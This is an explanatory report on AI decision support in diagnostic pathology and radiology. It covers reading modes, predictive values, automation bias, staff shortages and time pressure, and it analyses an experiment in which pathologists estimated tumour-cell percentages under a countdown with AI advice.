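# AI Decision Support in Routine Diagnosis under Workload Pressure

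## What is clinical decision support, and where does it enter a diagnosis?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, while the clinician makes the final decision. In diagnosis, the advice may be a finding, a grade, a measurement or a list of possible diseases. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue, now receive such advice from AI models that analyse images of microscope slides, and radiologists receive it on mammograms and chest scans. Hospitals adopt these systems partly because they are short of diagnostic staff, so clinicians often have little time to check the advice.

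Official definitions are a bit wider than this. The eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS)*, a US government page, includes general information as well as patient-specific advice, and NHS England's *Supporting clinical decisions with health information technology* includes online reference works. The narrower sense is the useful one here because a patient-specific system works out whether the guidance fits the patient, a step that a reference work leaves to the clinician. This saves time but makes the system's mistakes easy to adopt.

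Computer-based clinical decision support systems date from the 1970s, when they connected poorly to other software, took a lot of time and seldom left academia, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*. Electronic health records brought them into hospitals. A 2009 US law rewarded hospitals for installing health information technology, and by 2017 more than 90% of hospitals had electronic records with some form of decision support, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). AI decision support reached pathology later. In September 2021 the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorised Paige Prostate, a program that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* records this as a first for AI in digital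 pathology.

### Alerts, image models and language models

A rule-based alert compares items in the patient's record with a condition that a person wrote in advance. For example, a warning appears if a doctor orders a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. In an NHS England example from Cambridge University Hospitals, an alert fires when a patient's observations meet the criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and prompts then lead the clinician through the tests and the choice of antibiotic. Anyone can read the rule and see why the alert fired. The usual problem is too many alerts. Where designers set the threshold badly, up to 95% of alerts can be inconsequential, and clinicians start to ignore them, including the ones that matter, which is known as alert fatigue.

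Image-analysis models learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, which three health boards in Wales evaluated on stomach biopsies. Its training set held about 1.7 million small image patches from 4,273 slides, which 31 senior pathologists had annotated. Given a new slide, the software separates tissue from background and blur, sorts the tissue into 34 groups (normal, inflamed, various tumours and so on), draws a coloured map of suspicious areas, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. People must choose the score above which the software raises an alert. The Welsh team chose it using a separate set of 150 cases, accepting more false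 alarms in order to miss fewer lesions. Tools of this kind are narrow. In breast pathology there are commercial products for grading tumours, counting dividing cells and finding cancer in lymph nodes, but according to *World Health Organization classification of tumours of the breast 6th edition 2026*, no single product helps with every element of a report.

A large language model is a model trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A clinician can give it the history, the test results and a description of the findings, and it returns a commentary on which diagnoses fit, what counts against them and which test to order next. Related generative systems draft the report itself. In June 2026 the company Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted a Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text, according to Imaging Technology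 News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). (The designation speeds a device through review. It does not permit sale.)

Advice in prose, unlike a score, has no threshold to adjust, so it is much harder to give it a single error rate. It also reads like reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output warrants, though it notes that none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

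### One biopsy, from formalin to signed report

Suppose a urologist takes needle biopsies from a man's prostate. The clinic puts the tissue in formalin to preserve it. University Hospitals Sussex's *Histopathology*, an English laboratory's guide for doctors who send it specimens, allows at least 12 hours for this and another night for processing. The next day, laboratory staff set the tissue in a block of wax and cut thin sections on a microtome, which Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust's *Histopathology* (2025) compares to a meat slicer. According to Lancet Laboratories' *A guide to tissue processing* (2019), the sections are 3 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick so that light can pass through them. Staff mount them on glass and stain them with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard pair of dyes.

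All of this takes a day or two, and an image model cannot shorten it because there is no image yet. This matters for any claim about turnaround time, which runs from a case's arrival in the laboratory to the authorised report and so includes this period.

The laboratory then scans the slide, if it has the equipment. Only a minority of English laboratories have fully operational digital pathology, according to *Impact of AI in diagnostics and pathology* (2026), an expert workshop report from Health Innovation Oxford and Thames Valley and the Centre for Personalised Medicine. Once the slide is digitised, AI can act at several points.

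Decision support can check the quality of a slide scan. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists modules that detect out-of-focus areas, folded tissue and incomplete coverage before anyone signs the case out. If the laboratory rescans a bad slide straight away, the pathologist doesn't discover the problem halfway through a reading.

Decision support can reorder the worklist. Laboratories normally sort cases into urgent and routine based on the referral and what the clinician saw, which give little information about the tissue. In the Welsh evaluation, 6 of the 40 stomach cancers were in the routine queue, where the median wait ranged from 14 to 26 working days depending on the health board. The software flagged all six. But Aslam and colleagues, some of whom work for the software's maker, simulated the reordering after pathologists had reported the cases, so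 they counted the cancers that could have moved up the queue but did not measure days saved.

Clinical decision support can advise the pathologist during the reading of a slide. Some tools show a coloured map over the tissue when the pathologist opens the slide, with red for a high likelihood of cancer and green for a low one. Others propose a grade or estimate the tumour cell percentage, which is the share of cells in an area that are tumour cells. Pathologists use this percentage to decide whether a genetic test will be reliable.

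Decision support can influence whether a pathologist orders extra stains. When the routine stain leaves a diagnosis uncertain, the pathologist orders immunohistochemistry, in which antibodies mark particular proteins in the tissue. Special stains take several days, according to the Sussex guide. A pathologist who finds the AI output reassuring may decide against ordering them. In *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory*, an account of one hospital network in Antwerp, Deman, Broeckx and colleagues (2025) also foresee software that orders the stains automatically when the probability of a lesion crosses a set level.

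Decision support software can also fill in the report. In Antwerp, it partly completes a structured form, which the pathologist corrects and validates before the data pass into the laboratory's database and the patient's record. This saves typing, but a pre-filled field is also a form of advice, because leaving it alone takes less effort than changing it.

### Who reads first

The same model, with the same accuracy, can leave very different amounts of work and judgement to the clinician, depending on when its output appears and what the hospital does with it.

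In a second read, the clinician examines the case and records a judgement before seeing the AI's output. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, applied this strictly in one phase of the Articulate Pro study, where pathologists locked their report, extra stains included, before they opened the AI result. A second read can catch mistakes, but it can hardly make the reading itself faster, because the clinician still does a complete unaided reading and then has to settle any disagreement with the AI.

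In a concurrent read, the clinician sees the software's output while examining the case. The clinician still has to judge each flagged area and, in principle, search everything the software left unflagged, but nothing enforces that search. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies of chest scans in which concurrent reading took less time than second reading, with slightly poorer performance. A concurrent read leaves no record of what the clinician would have concluded alone.

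Triage covers two practices. One only changes the order of the queue, and every case still gets a full reading. The other uses the AI's score to decide how many people read a case, or whether anyone does. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, found AI used in this double reading in three ways: as an independent second reader, as a triage step that sets the number of human readers, and as an annotation on the image, with the humans deciding as before. Where a low score sends a mammogram to a single radiologist, no colleague is there to catch what that radiologist misses.

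Autonomous reporting removes the clinician from some cases altogether, so strictly speaking it is not decision support in those cases. The thoracic imaging guide stated that no system was yet licensed to read first and leave the radiologist to check only its results. Blake (2026) reports in a trade news article, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, that breast screening has since gone further. The company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 to issue reports on normal breast screens in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. Radiologists still read the examinations that the software does not clear, and presumably have some duty to audit the rest.

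Clinicians may use software differently from its official mode. Participants in a workshop run by Health Innovation Oxford and Thames Valley and the Centre for Personalised Medicine considered a case in which software reports no cancer in 30 of 100 samples. In principle, the pathologist can set those 30 aside. But the pathologist in this case has found cancer in such samples before and has to sign the results, so still reads all 100 in full, and the software saves little or no time.

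### What a flag is worth

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Both start from the truth about the patient and ask what the tool does. The clinician has the opposite problem: the flag is on the screen and the truth is unknown. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that really have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that really do not. Both depend on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the cases that reach the tool:

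positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A tool with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity could be used on 10,000 cases in a prostate biopsy service and 10,000 in breast screening. About 60% of the biopsy cases might be cancer (an audit of the three Articulate Pro hospitals found between 55% and 76%), compared with about 0.6% of the screening cases.

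| Out of 10,000 cases | Prostate biopsies (60% cancer) | Breast screening (0.6% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 5,700 | 57 |
| Cancers missed | 300 | 3 |
| False alarms | 400 | 994 |
| Correctly cleared | 3,600 | 8,946 |
| Positive predictive value | 93% | 5% |
| Negative predictive value | 92% | 99.97% |

Among the prostate biopsies, a hurried reader who accepts every flag without looking will be right 93% of the time, but will also accept the flags on 400 men without cancer. Because skipping the check rarely leads to an error, the reader has little reason to keep checking. In screening, there are about 17 false alarms for every cancer, so experience teaches hurried readers to dismiss flags. A reader who dismissed every flag would also be right about 95% of the time, but would dismiss every cancer the tool had found.

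Cleared cases are less reliably cancer-free in the prostate service than in breast screening. One in 13 cleared prostate biopsies contains cancer, compared with about one in 3,000 cleared mammograms. A reader with a few spare minutes should therefore spend them on the cleared cases in the prostate service and on the flagged cases in breast screening.

Real tools show the same pattern. At one Articulate Pro hospital, the AI's specificity during the second-read phase was only 59%, yet its positive predictive value was 93%, because 211 of the 250 cases were cancerous or suspicious. Its results were judged against the pathologist's final diagnosis, made after seeing the AI output, which probably makes the tool look more accurate than it is. The Welsh stomach software had a specificity of 98% for low-grade dysplasia, an early precancerous change, but only 12 of 842 cases had it. The software flagged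 all 12 and raised 17 false alarms, giving a positive predictive value of 41%. Comparing the two products on predictive value alone would therefore wrongly suggest that Articulate Pro was the more specific.

False alarms also take time, since somebody has to rule each one out. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that this is why detection and triage algorithms can in some ways slow radiologists down.

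### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when it contradicts one's own evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, distinguishes two kinds of mistake it produces. A commission error is following a wrong suggestion, as when the map shows red over a harmless gland and the pathologist reports cancer. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it.

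The terms "errors of commission" and "errors of omission" have different meanings in patient-safety writing and in the study of automation bias. AHRQ credits decision support with preventing errors of commission, such as ordering an excessive dose, and errors of omission, such as forgetting a needed drug, regardless of what a computer advised. Automation-bias research uses both terms for mistakes relative to the machine's output.

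Omission errors are harder to guard against, because a clinician can check a wrong flag and disagree with it but has nothing to examine when a flag is missing. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, argues that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as active reassurance, and that the danger grows as they trust the system more. Some experimental evidence supports this concern. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants whose software failed to raise an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants without software. Participants also acted on false alerts, but omission errors were somewhat more common overall. That difference was statistically significant only when the task was simple and the experimenters interrupted it.

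The table above shows how many AI errors could lead to each mistake, with 400 false alarms and 300 missed cancers among the prostate biopsies, and 994 false alarms and 3 missed cancers in screening. How many of them turn into wrong reports depends on the reader. A wrong report that agrees with a wrong output isn't always due to automation bias, since the pathologist might have made the same mistake alone. To tell the difference, an investigator needs to know what clinicians conclude without the AI, either from a comparison group or from a judgement each reader recorded beforehand. A second read routinely produces that record, but a hospital that goes straight to concurrent reading has to collect it some other way.

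## How short of time are diagnostic services, and what does haste do to accuracy?

Checking an AI's suggestion takes time, and British diagnostic departments have less of it each year. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every UK radiology department answered, the UK is short of 2,313 full-time consultant (senior specialist) radiologists. That is a 32% shortfall, up from 29% a year earlier, and the College forecasts 40% by 2030. In England the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, rose by 9% in a year, while the UK's consultant radiologist workforce grew by 4.3%. Even so, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice the share in 2024. Departments spent £362 million on outsourcing, extra paid sessions and temporary doctors, but the College reports that 90% of radiology leaders worry that outsourced reports need double-checking.

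The pathology figures are older and rougher. The Royal College of Pathologists (2025) gives a UK vacancy rate of 12% for consultants in histopathology, the branch that examines tissue, but that figure dates from 2018. It also counts only unfilled funded posts, whereas the radiologists' 32% is the gap between the workforce and the number of doctors their College thinks safe care requires. A hospital that has funded too few posts can therefore have no vacancies and still be badly short of doctors.

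The Royal College of Pathologists estimates that demand for pathology of all kinds grows by about 10% a year, though no national dataset records the workload. For tissue work (histopathology) alone, the College's *The pathology workforce* gives average growth of about 4.5% a year since 2007, a rate that doubles the number of requests in 16 years. The Institute of Biomedical Science's *Review 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of providers meet the 7- or 10-day turnaround targets for histopathology, and that 84% of NHS trusts, the bodies that run English hospitals, have at least one vacancy for a consultant pathologist.

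Pathologists report being short of time. In the Royal College of Pathologists' *Workforce census* of early 2025, 54% said they could not finish their daily workload in the time they had, and 60% of consultants said they worked beyond their contracted hours in a typical week. Only 31% of the 9,539 people invited replied, and the bias could run either way, since overworked people have more reason to respond but less time to do so.

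*Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes a labour crisis and a shortage of radiologists in the United States. Many American practices tie pay to the volume of work, so as fees fall, radiologists read more scans to keep their income. In South Africa, the bottleneck can come earlier, with the radiographers who take the images. Doctors interviewed for *Doctors’ perspectives on the quality of medical imaging in public hospitals* described one or two radiographers covering a hospital after hours, and substantial delays. The interviews don't establish how many radiographers there are, but software that interprets images would not relieve this shortage.

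### Minutes per case

A full-time UK consultant radiologist is contracted for about 42 hours a week and spends 48% of them, or roughly 20 hours, on reports. Over the past five years, the number of complex scans has grown by an average of 5.9% a year and the consultant workforce by 3.9%. If consultants had read all the extra scans without each spending more hours on reporting, the time per scan would have fallen by about 9%, and a scan given 20 minutes in 2020 would get 18 now. Outsourcing has absorbed some of the extra work.

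Figures from other countries show shorter times. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* includes a survey of 35 radiologists in the south of France, 80% of whom read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift, which leaves less than 12 minutes per scan. An American radiologist in private practice with a typical annual output, working only on abdominal CT, would read about 34 scans a day. Seven hours of uninterrupted reading would allow 12 minutes per scan, and 90 minutes of calls, breaks and meetings would reduce this to just under 10. An average CT examination had 679 images in 2010, so the radiologist would have less than a second for each image. Nobody counts British pathologists' cases nationally, so the same calculation cannot be done for them as a whole.

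### Four kinds of time pressure

Workload pressure takes several forms. A clinician may have a fixed number of seconds or minutes for a case, or no limit on any single case but dozens waiting. Colleagues and phone calls may interrupt the reading. The clinician may also be tired after many hours at work, even if the queue is short. A bad shift can combine all of these, but an experiment usually recreates only one or two.

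Countdowns are the easiest form of time pressure to recreate, and researchers have used one to test pathologists who receive AI advice. *The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) used time limits without AI. It tested 24 residents (doctors in specialist training) in obstetrics and gynaecology at the University of Messina, Italy, on 60 written multiple-choice cases, 40 untimed and 20 timed. Their accuracy was 73.2% on the untimed cases and 49.6% on the timed ones.

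Some of this drop probably has nothing to do with haste, because the timed cases seem to have been harder. Eight large language models answered the same cases, and their accuracy also fell, from 76.9% to 67.5%, although time pressure does not affect a model the way it affects a person. Martinelli and colleagues adjusted for difficulty with a factor of 1.139, which matches the ratio between the models' two scores. This raises the residents' timed score to 56.5%, leaving a fall of about 17 percentage points. The adjustment is valid only if the cases that are harder for a model are harder for a resident to the same degree, which is far from certain.

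Written cases also resemble only part of diagnostic work. The writer of a multiple-choice case has already picked out the relevant findings and listed the possible answers. A pathologist has to find the abnormal area on the slide and can then order another stain, ask a colleague or return to the case later. The residents had none of these options. The study is therefore decent evidence that a time limit impairs trainees' reasoning, but it did not test their ability to search an image, and the main text doesn't give the length of the limit.

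The effect of a time limit on reading images depends on how visible the disease is. In laboratory tests, radiologists missed more cancers on chest X-rays when they had a second or less than when they had at least four seconds. In some of these tests, four seconds gave results similar to unlimited viewing. They noticed obvious cancers almost every time in a quarter of a second, and sometimes missed subtle ones even with no limit. In another experiment, five radiologists read at twice their usual speed, and their average number of major misses in 12 examinations rose from 1.2 to 3.2. One of the five missed fewer when reading faster, so the result may not hold for radiologists in general.

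Hospitals rarely time each case, so the evidence on long queues comes from routine records. In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) counted 643 errors by specialists in brain and spine imaging at one US academic hospital between 2014 and 2020. They drew on corrected reports and on routine checks, in which radiologists reviewed three randomly chosen scans whenever they were on clinical duty. The error rate was 1.34 per 1,000 scans on shifts of 19 scans or fewer and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90 scans, or 2.26 times as high (the paper's "226% higher" is a mistake).

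Those rates are far below the 2% to 6% other researchers report for major radiology errors, so the hospital's checks evidently caught only a fraction of them. Ivanovic and colleagues did not adjust for the difficulty of the scans. They also chose the cut-points that separated the groups most sharply, so 19 scans is not a proven safe number for other hospitals.

*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) covers 2.9 million examinations from a practice that reads scans remotely. Radiologists averaged 13 examinations an hour on shifts with an error that affected patient care, and 11 an hour on shifts without one. Part of this gap arises because a shift with more scans has more chances to contain an error, even if the risk per scan stays the same. The same applies to a comparison in Health Imaging's *Experts call for guidelines limiting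 interpretations during busy shifts*, where error-free shifts averaged 34 scans and shifts with errors averaged 47. Ivanovic and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2024 paper by dividing the number of errors by the number of scans.

Ivanovic and other colleagues had earlier compared 564 scans containing an error with 1,019 that did not, according to Radiology Business. Errors were more common on busier shifts and on scans that took longer to read. Medical Xpress' *Diagnostic errors in neuroradiology* (2023) reports that both links appeared on weekdays but not at weekends. Scans that took longer probably had more errors because difficult scans take more time and are easier to get wrong, so a short reading time on one scan is poor evidence of carelessness.

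Haste may matter more for finding an abnormality than for interpreting it. *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* compared cases where the radiologist overlooked an abnormality with cases where the radiologist saw it but misjudged it. Radiologists who overlooked an abnormality were reading faster (6.01 cases an hour against 5.03) and were later in their shift (around the 24th case against the 18th). An AI that marks suspicious areas could prevent some of these oversights, though it could also lead radiologists to miss abnormalities it leaves unmarked.

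Interruptions are common in radiology. In one study, on-call radiologists took an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour night shift, one every ten minutes, and spent 108 minutes on the phone. After each call, the radiologist has to remember which parts of the image still need searching. This problem remains even when there is plenty of time for the case, and experiments that use a countdown in a quiet room do not reproduce it.

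Fatigue builds up over a shift. Radiologists were less accurate at detecting bone fractures and lung nodules after a day of reading images than at the start, and they reported more eye strain. Hanna and colleagues found that errors were most frequent about nine hours into a shift, although Health Imaging notes that the number of consecutive days worked made no significant difference. Tired readers can also raise more false alarms. In a study described by The Hospitalist, less experienced radiologists using three-dimensional mammography recalled more healthy women later in the day.

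A lighter load and proper rest may offset fatigue. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, supervisors corrected emergency reports no more often at night than by day. Night staff had about 20 reports an hour to write, compared with 26 by day, and the hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. The comparison can't separate the effect of rest from that of the lighter load.

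### Should hospitals cap caseloads?

Some professional bodies already recommend limits on reading speed. Ivanovic and colleagues cite a 2012 guideline from the Royal College of Radiologists of up to two complex CT or MRI scans an hour, or six of any kind, and a 2022 Japanese guideline of up to four examinations an hour. The American College of Radiology has no equivalent. Ivanovic and colleagues want neuroradiologists to read no more than 19 to 26 scans a shift. On their figures, a limit of 19 would lower the error rate from 2.36 to 1.34 per 1,000 scans, a cut of 43%. The paper prints 57%, which is the share of errors that would remain. Parikh and Lexa also think workload limits are necessary to reduce errors. They doubt that AI can substitute for limits, because it would only delay the problem if the work still exceeded what a radiologist can safely do.

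Opponents of mandatory caps agree that speed must harm accuracy at some point, but argue that nobody knows where that point is. It probably differs between readers and between kinds of scan. In one study of trainee specialists reading body CT, most made more errors at night, but 10 of the 32 made fewer. Forcing a fast, accurate reader to slow down might add mistakes, since the observations trainees made late in reading an image were more often false alarms than real findings. A legal minimum reading time per image would make little sense, though a US malpractice claim has already relied on a radiologist's recorded reading time.

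Opponents cite the 80-hour weekly limit on American trainee doctors' work as a cautionary example. The chairman of the New York commission behind the rule later admitted working it out informally on his porch. Trainees slept better under such limits, but a pooled analysis found no uniform benefit to patient safety.

A cap on workload also needs a unit of measurement. According to *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training*, European hospitals have no standard way to measure radiology workload, and sites calculate it very differently. Counting scans gives a normal head CT the same weight as a complicated cancer follow-up, and limiting scans per hour does not prevent ten-hour shifts.

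Much of the disagreement is about what happens to the scans above the cap. A department whose radiologists read 40 scans a shift would need twice as many shifts to keep up at 20, and the UK already has a third fewer consultants than it needs. Without more staff, a cap would prevent some reading errors but delay diagnoses, and about 80% of clinical directors in the UK census already knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages. The evidence is too weak to support a single national cap, but it justifies avoiding the most extreme shifts. The hospital that Ivanovic and colleagues studied began by changing its workflow to reduce the heaviest loads, without adding shifts.

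## What does time pressure do to pathologists who receive AI advice?

A group led from the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany tested whether AI advice protects pathologists' accuracy under time pressure. Its one experiment, with 28 pathology staff, led to three papers. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz et al., 2024) measures how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024) examines cases where the pathologist and the AI made similar mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach et al., 2026) extends the first paper to cover anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a value one has already seen.

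All three papers analyse the same 560 AI-assisted estimates, so they cannot confirm each other. The group believes it was the first to study these biases systematically in pathology, but there was at least one earlier study. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* describes a small study by Meyer in which pathologists were willing to trust AI whether or not it was accurate.

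### Estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

The participants estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in small images taken from stained slides. This is hard to judge by eye because tumour cells are often much larger than the immune cells around them, so a tumour can fill half the image and still contribute far fewer than half the cells. Counting every cell would solve the problem but takes too long for routine work.

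Pathologists disagree widely about tumour cell percentage even without a time limit. *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* (2014) compared nine pathologists' estimates for 47 lung tumour samples with a manual count. The pathologists chose from bands, most of them ten percentage points wide. The lowest and highest estimates for the same sample were 6.3 bands apart on average, and a third of all estimates were at least three bands away from the count.

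Of the 28 participants in the Ingolstadt experiment, 25 were pathologists, two were trainees and one was a non-physician who worked with pathology samples. Fifteen had more than 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage on 20 images without AI advice, and two weeks later on the same images with it. The images came from three public collections of breast and bowel cancer in which experts had checked the labels on individual cells, so the investigators could compare each estimate with a true percentage.

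Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues first calculated that a participant needed about seven seconds to decide and type an answer. Pilot testers found that too short, so the team allowed ten seconds, the average pace of the fastest tester. A bar on the screen shrank and turned from mint to reddish as the time ran out. After three-quarters of the time, the software blurred the image and the AI's output. Participants could still submit an answer after the countdown ended.

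The AI was a working model that detected the cells in an image, classified each as tumour or non-tumour, and calculated the percentage of tumour cells. The team had trained it on only one of the three collections, and it performed poorly on some images from the other two. Its detections were very accurate on about half of the 20 images and contained many errors on the rest. The team wanted this mix so they could observe how pathologists respond to a real model's mistakes.

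Participants saw the AI's percentage alongside two example cells, one that the model had confidently classified as tumour and one as non-tumour. They could also switch on coloured dots showing how the model had classified each cell. They could use the dots to check the advice, since tumour-coloured dots scattered over immune cells would suggest that the percentage was too high. But they had little time to do this in the few seconds before the blur.

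### Why 25% matters

Genetic tests need a minimum percentage of tumour cells because the laboratory extracts DNA from the whole sample, and DNA from normal cells dilutes DNA from the tumour. If a mutation affects one of the two copies of a gene in every tumour cell, a sample with 30% tumour cells carries the mutation in 15% of its copies of that gene, and a sample with 20% carries it in 10%. Below some level, the test cannot distinguish the mutation from background noise.

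Rosbach and colleagues set the threshold at 25% tumour cells, the minimum that direct DNA sequencing requires. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. This measure is coarse, because if the true value is 30%, an estimate of 80% counts as correct and one of 24% as wrong.

Overestimating the percentage of tumour cells in a sample is usually more dangerous than underestimating it. If the laboratory tests a sample with too little tumour DNA, it can miss a mutation, and the patient may not get a drug that targets it. Dufraing, van Krieken and colleagues (2019), in *Neoplastic cell percentage estimation in tissue samples for molecular oncology*, recommend that laboratories add a warning to a negative result when the percentage is below the test's threshold. After an overestimate, the laboratory sees no reason to add the warning, so an unreliable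 negative result looks reliable. Underestimating may lead to an unnecessary repeat biopsy, according to *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis*.

Both mistakes are common without AI or a countdown. In the lung tumour study, pathologists judged samples with less than 20% tumour cells to be above that limit in 27 of 72 readings (38%). In *Digital counting of tissue cells for molecular analysis*, two pathologists and a trainee assessed the same samples and placed 9%, 16% and 19% of them below 20%.

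### Measuring how far advice moves an estimate

Psychologists measure a person's response to advice by comparing three numbers: the person's first estimate, the advice and the final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person has moved:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

Someone who starts at 20%, receives advice of 30% and finishes at 25% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Rearranging the formula gives the final estimate as a weighted average:

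final = (1 − weight) × first + weight × advice

The measure can go below 0 or above 1. A person who starts at 20%, hears 30% and answers 15% has a weight of −0.5. An answer of 40% gives a weight of 2. To keep every value between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant based on distances, which they call automation reliance:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

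The two measures are equal when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. Outside that range, reliance does not show the direction of the change. The person who moved from 20% to 15%, away from the advice, has a reliance of 5 ÷ (15 + 5) = 0.25. Someone who ignored the AI but gave a slightly different answer two weeks later would therefore still appear to have relied on it.

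The team also fitted the weighted average directly to all 560 assisted estimates, using a regression that allowed for differences between participants. The regression gives one weight for the participants' first estimates and another for the AI's figures.

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. A pathologist who first estimates 20% and then sees AI advice of 30% would give a final estimate of 0.52 × 20 + 0.48 × 30 = 24.8% without the countdown and 0.46 × 20 + 0.54 × 30 = 25.4% with it. This difference of 0.6 percentage points crosses the 25% threshold and changes whether the sample qualifies for testing.

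If the true value is 20%, the AI has led the pathologist to approve a sample in which only about one gene copy in ten carries the mutation. A negative result would then be unreliable but carry no warning. If the true value is 30%, the same shift corrects a mistake and spares the patient another biopsy.

In the example, the countdown changes the decision because the pathologist crosses the threshold at a weight of 0.5, which lies between the average weights with and without the countdown. Few estimates are this close to the threshold. With advice of 40%, a weight of 0.25 would be enough, so the pathologist would cross with or without the countdown. With a first estimate of 15% and advice of 30%, the pathologist would need a weight of 0.67 and would cross in neither case. A modest rise in reliance can therefore leave the number of wrong decisions almost unchanged. Real reports are also less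 precise than the example. Dufraing and colleagues advise pathologists to estimate in steps of ten percentage points and to discuss cases near the threshold with the molecular laboratory.

### What the experiment found

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Mean error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
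| Mean error in negative consultations (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Regression weight on the AI's figure | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Regression weight on the first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Participants were more accurate with the AI than without it, and the difference was statistically significant. Their mean error fell by 13% without the countdown and by 20% with it, but the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). The harm from the countdown itself is also uncertain. In the unaided round, errors were larger under time pressure (one-sided p = 0.045), but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

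*Pathologist computer-aided diagnostic scoring of tumor cell fraction*, a Swiss national study that supplied some of the images for the Ingolstadt experiment, also found that AI helped with this task. Computer assistance reduced the spread of pathologists' estimates around the true value from 9.9 to 5.8 percentage points, and pathologists agreed with each other more.

The AI's effect on decisions at the 25% threshold was less favourable. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed the threshold to the AI's side. In 29 of these they corrected a mistake. The other 38 were negative consultations, in which a correct judgement becomes a wrong one after wrong advice. Mean error could still fall, because an estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing the threshold.

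The gap between 38 and 29 is small enough to be chance. The count also leaves out participants who changed their decisions against the AI's advice, so it doesn't measure the AI's net effect on decisions.

### What the 7% rate means

The 38 negative consultations are 7% of all 560 assisted estimates. Those 560 include many in which a negative consultation could not happen, because the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. The participants assessed images from public collections, and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026), an opinion article by the chief medical officer of a pathology software company, wrongly treats the 7% as a share of the cases in which the pathologist had initially been right, and as a count of real patients who received wrong answers.

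A negative consultation can happen only when the AI is wrong and the participant had been right alone, so the rate among those cases must be higher than 7%. As an invented example, suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of the 20 images, giving 140 estimates with wrong advice, and participants had been right alone in 100 of them. The 38 negative consultations would then be 38% of the opportunities.

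The 7% also depends on how often the model is wrong, because a better model would give pathologists fewer chances to follow bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues point out that their figure falls within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. This agreement is only weakly reassuring if the systems in those studies made mistakes at different rates.

A second pathology experiment, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had a much lower rate. Pathologists made 920 AI-assisted readings, eight for each of 115 cases. They missed the diagnosis in 35 readings, and the model was also wrong in 19 of those. In five readings, about 0.5% of the total, the pathologist had found the cancer when working without the AI. The shared errors came from only six cases, all with low model confidence scores.

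The rate of negative consultations was 7% both with and without the countdown, but 280 estimates per condition are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If the estimates are treated as independent, the data are compatible with time pressure raising or lowering the rate by about four percentage points.

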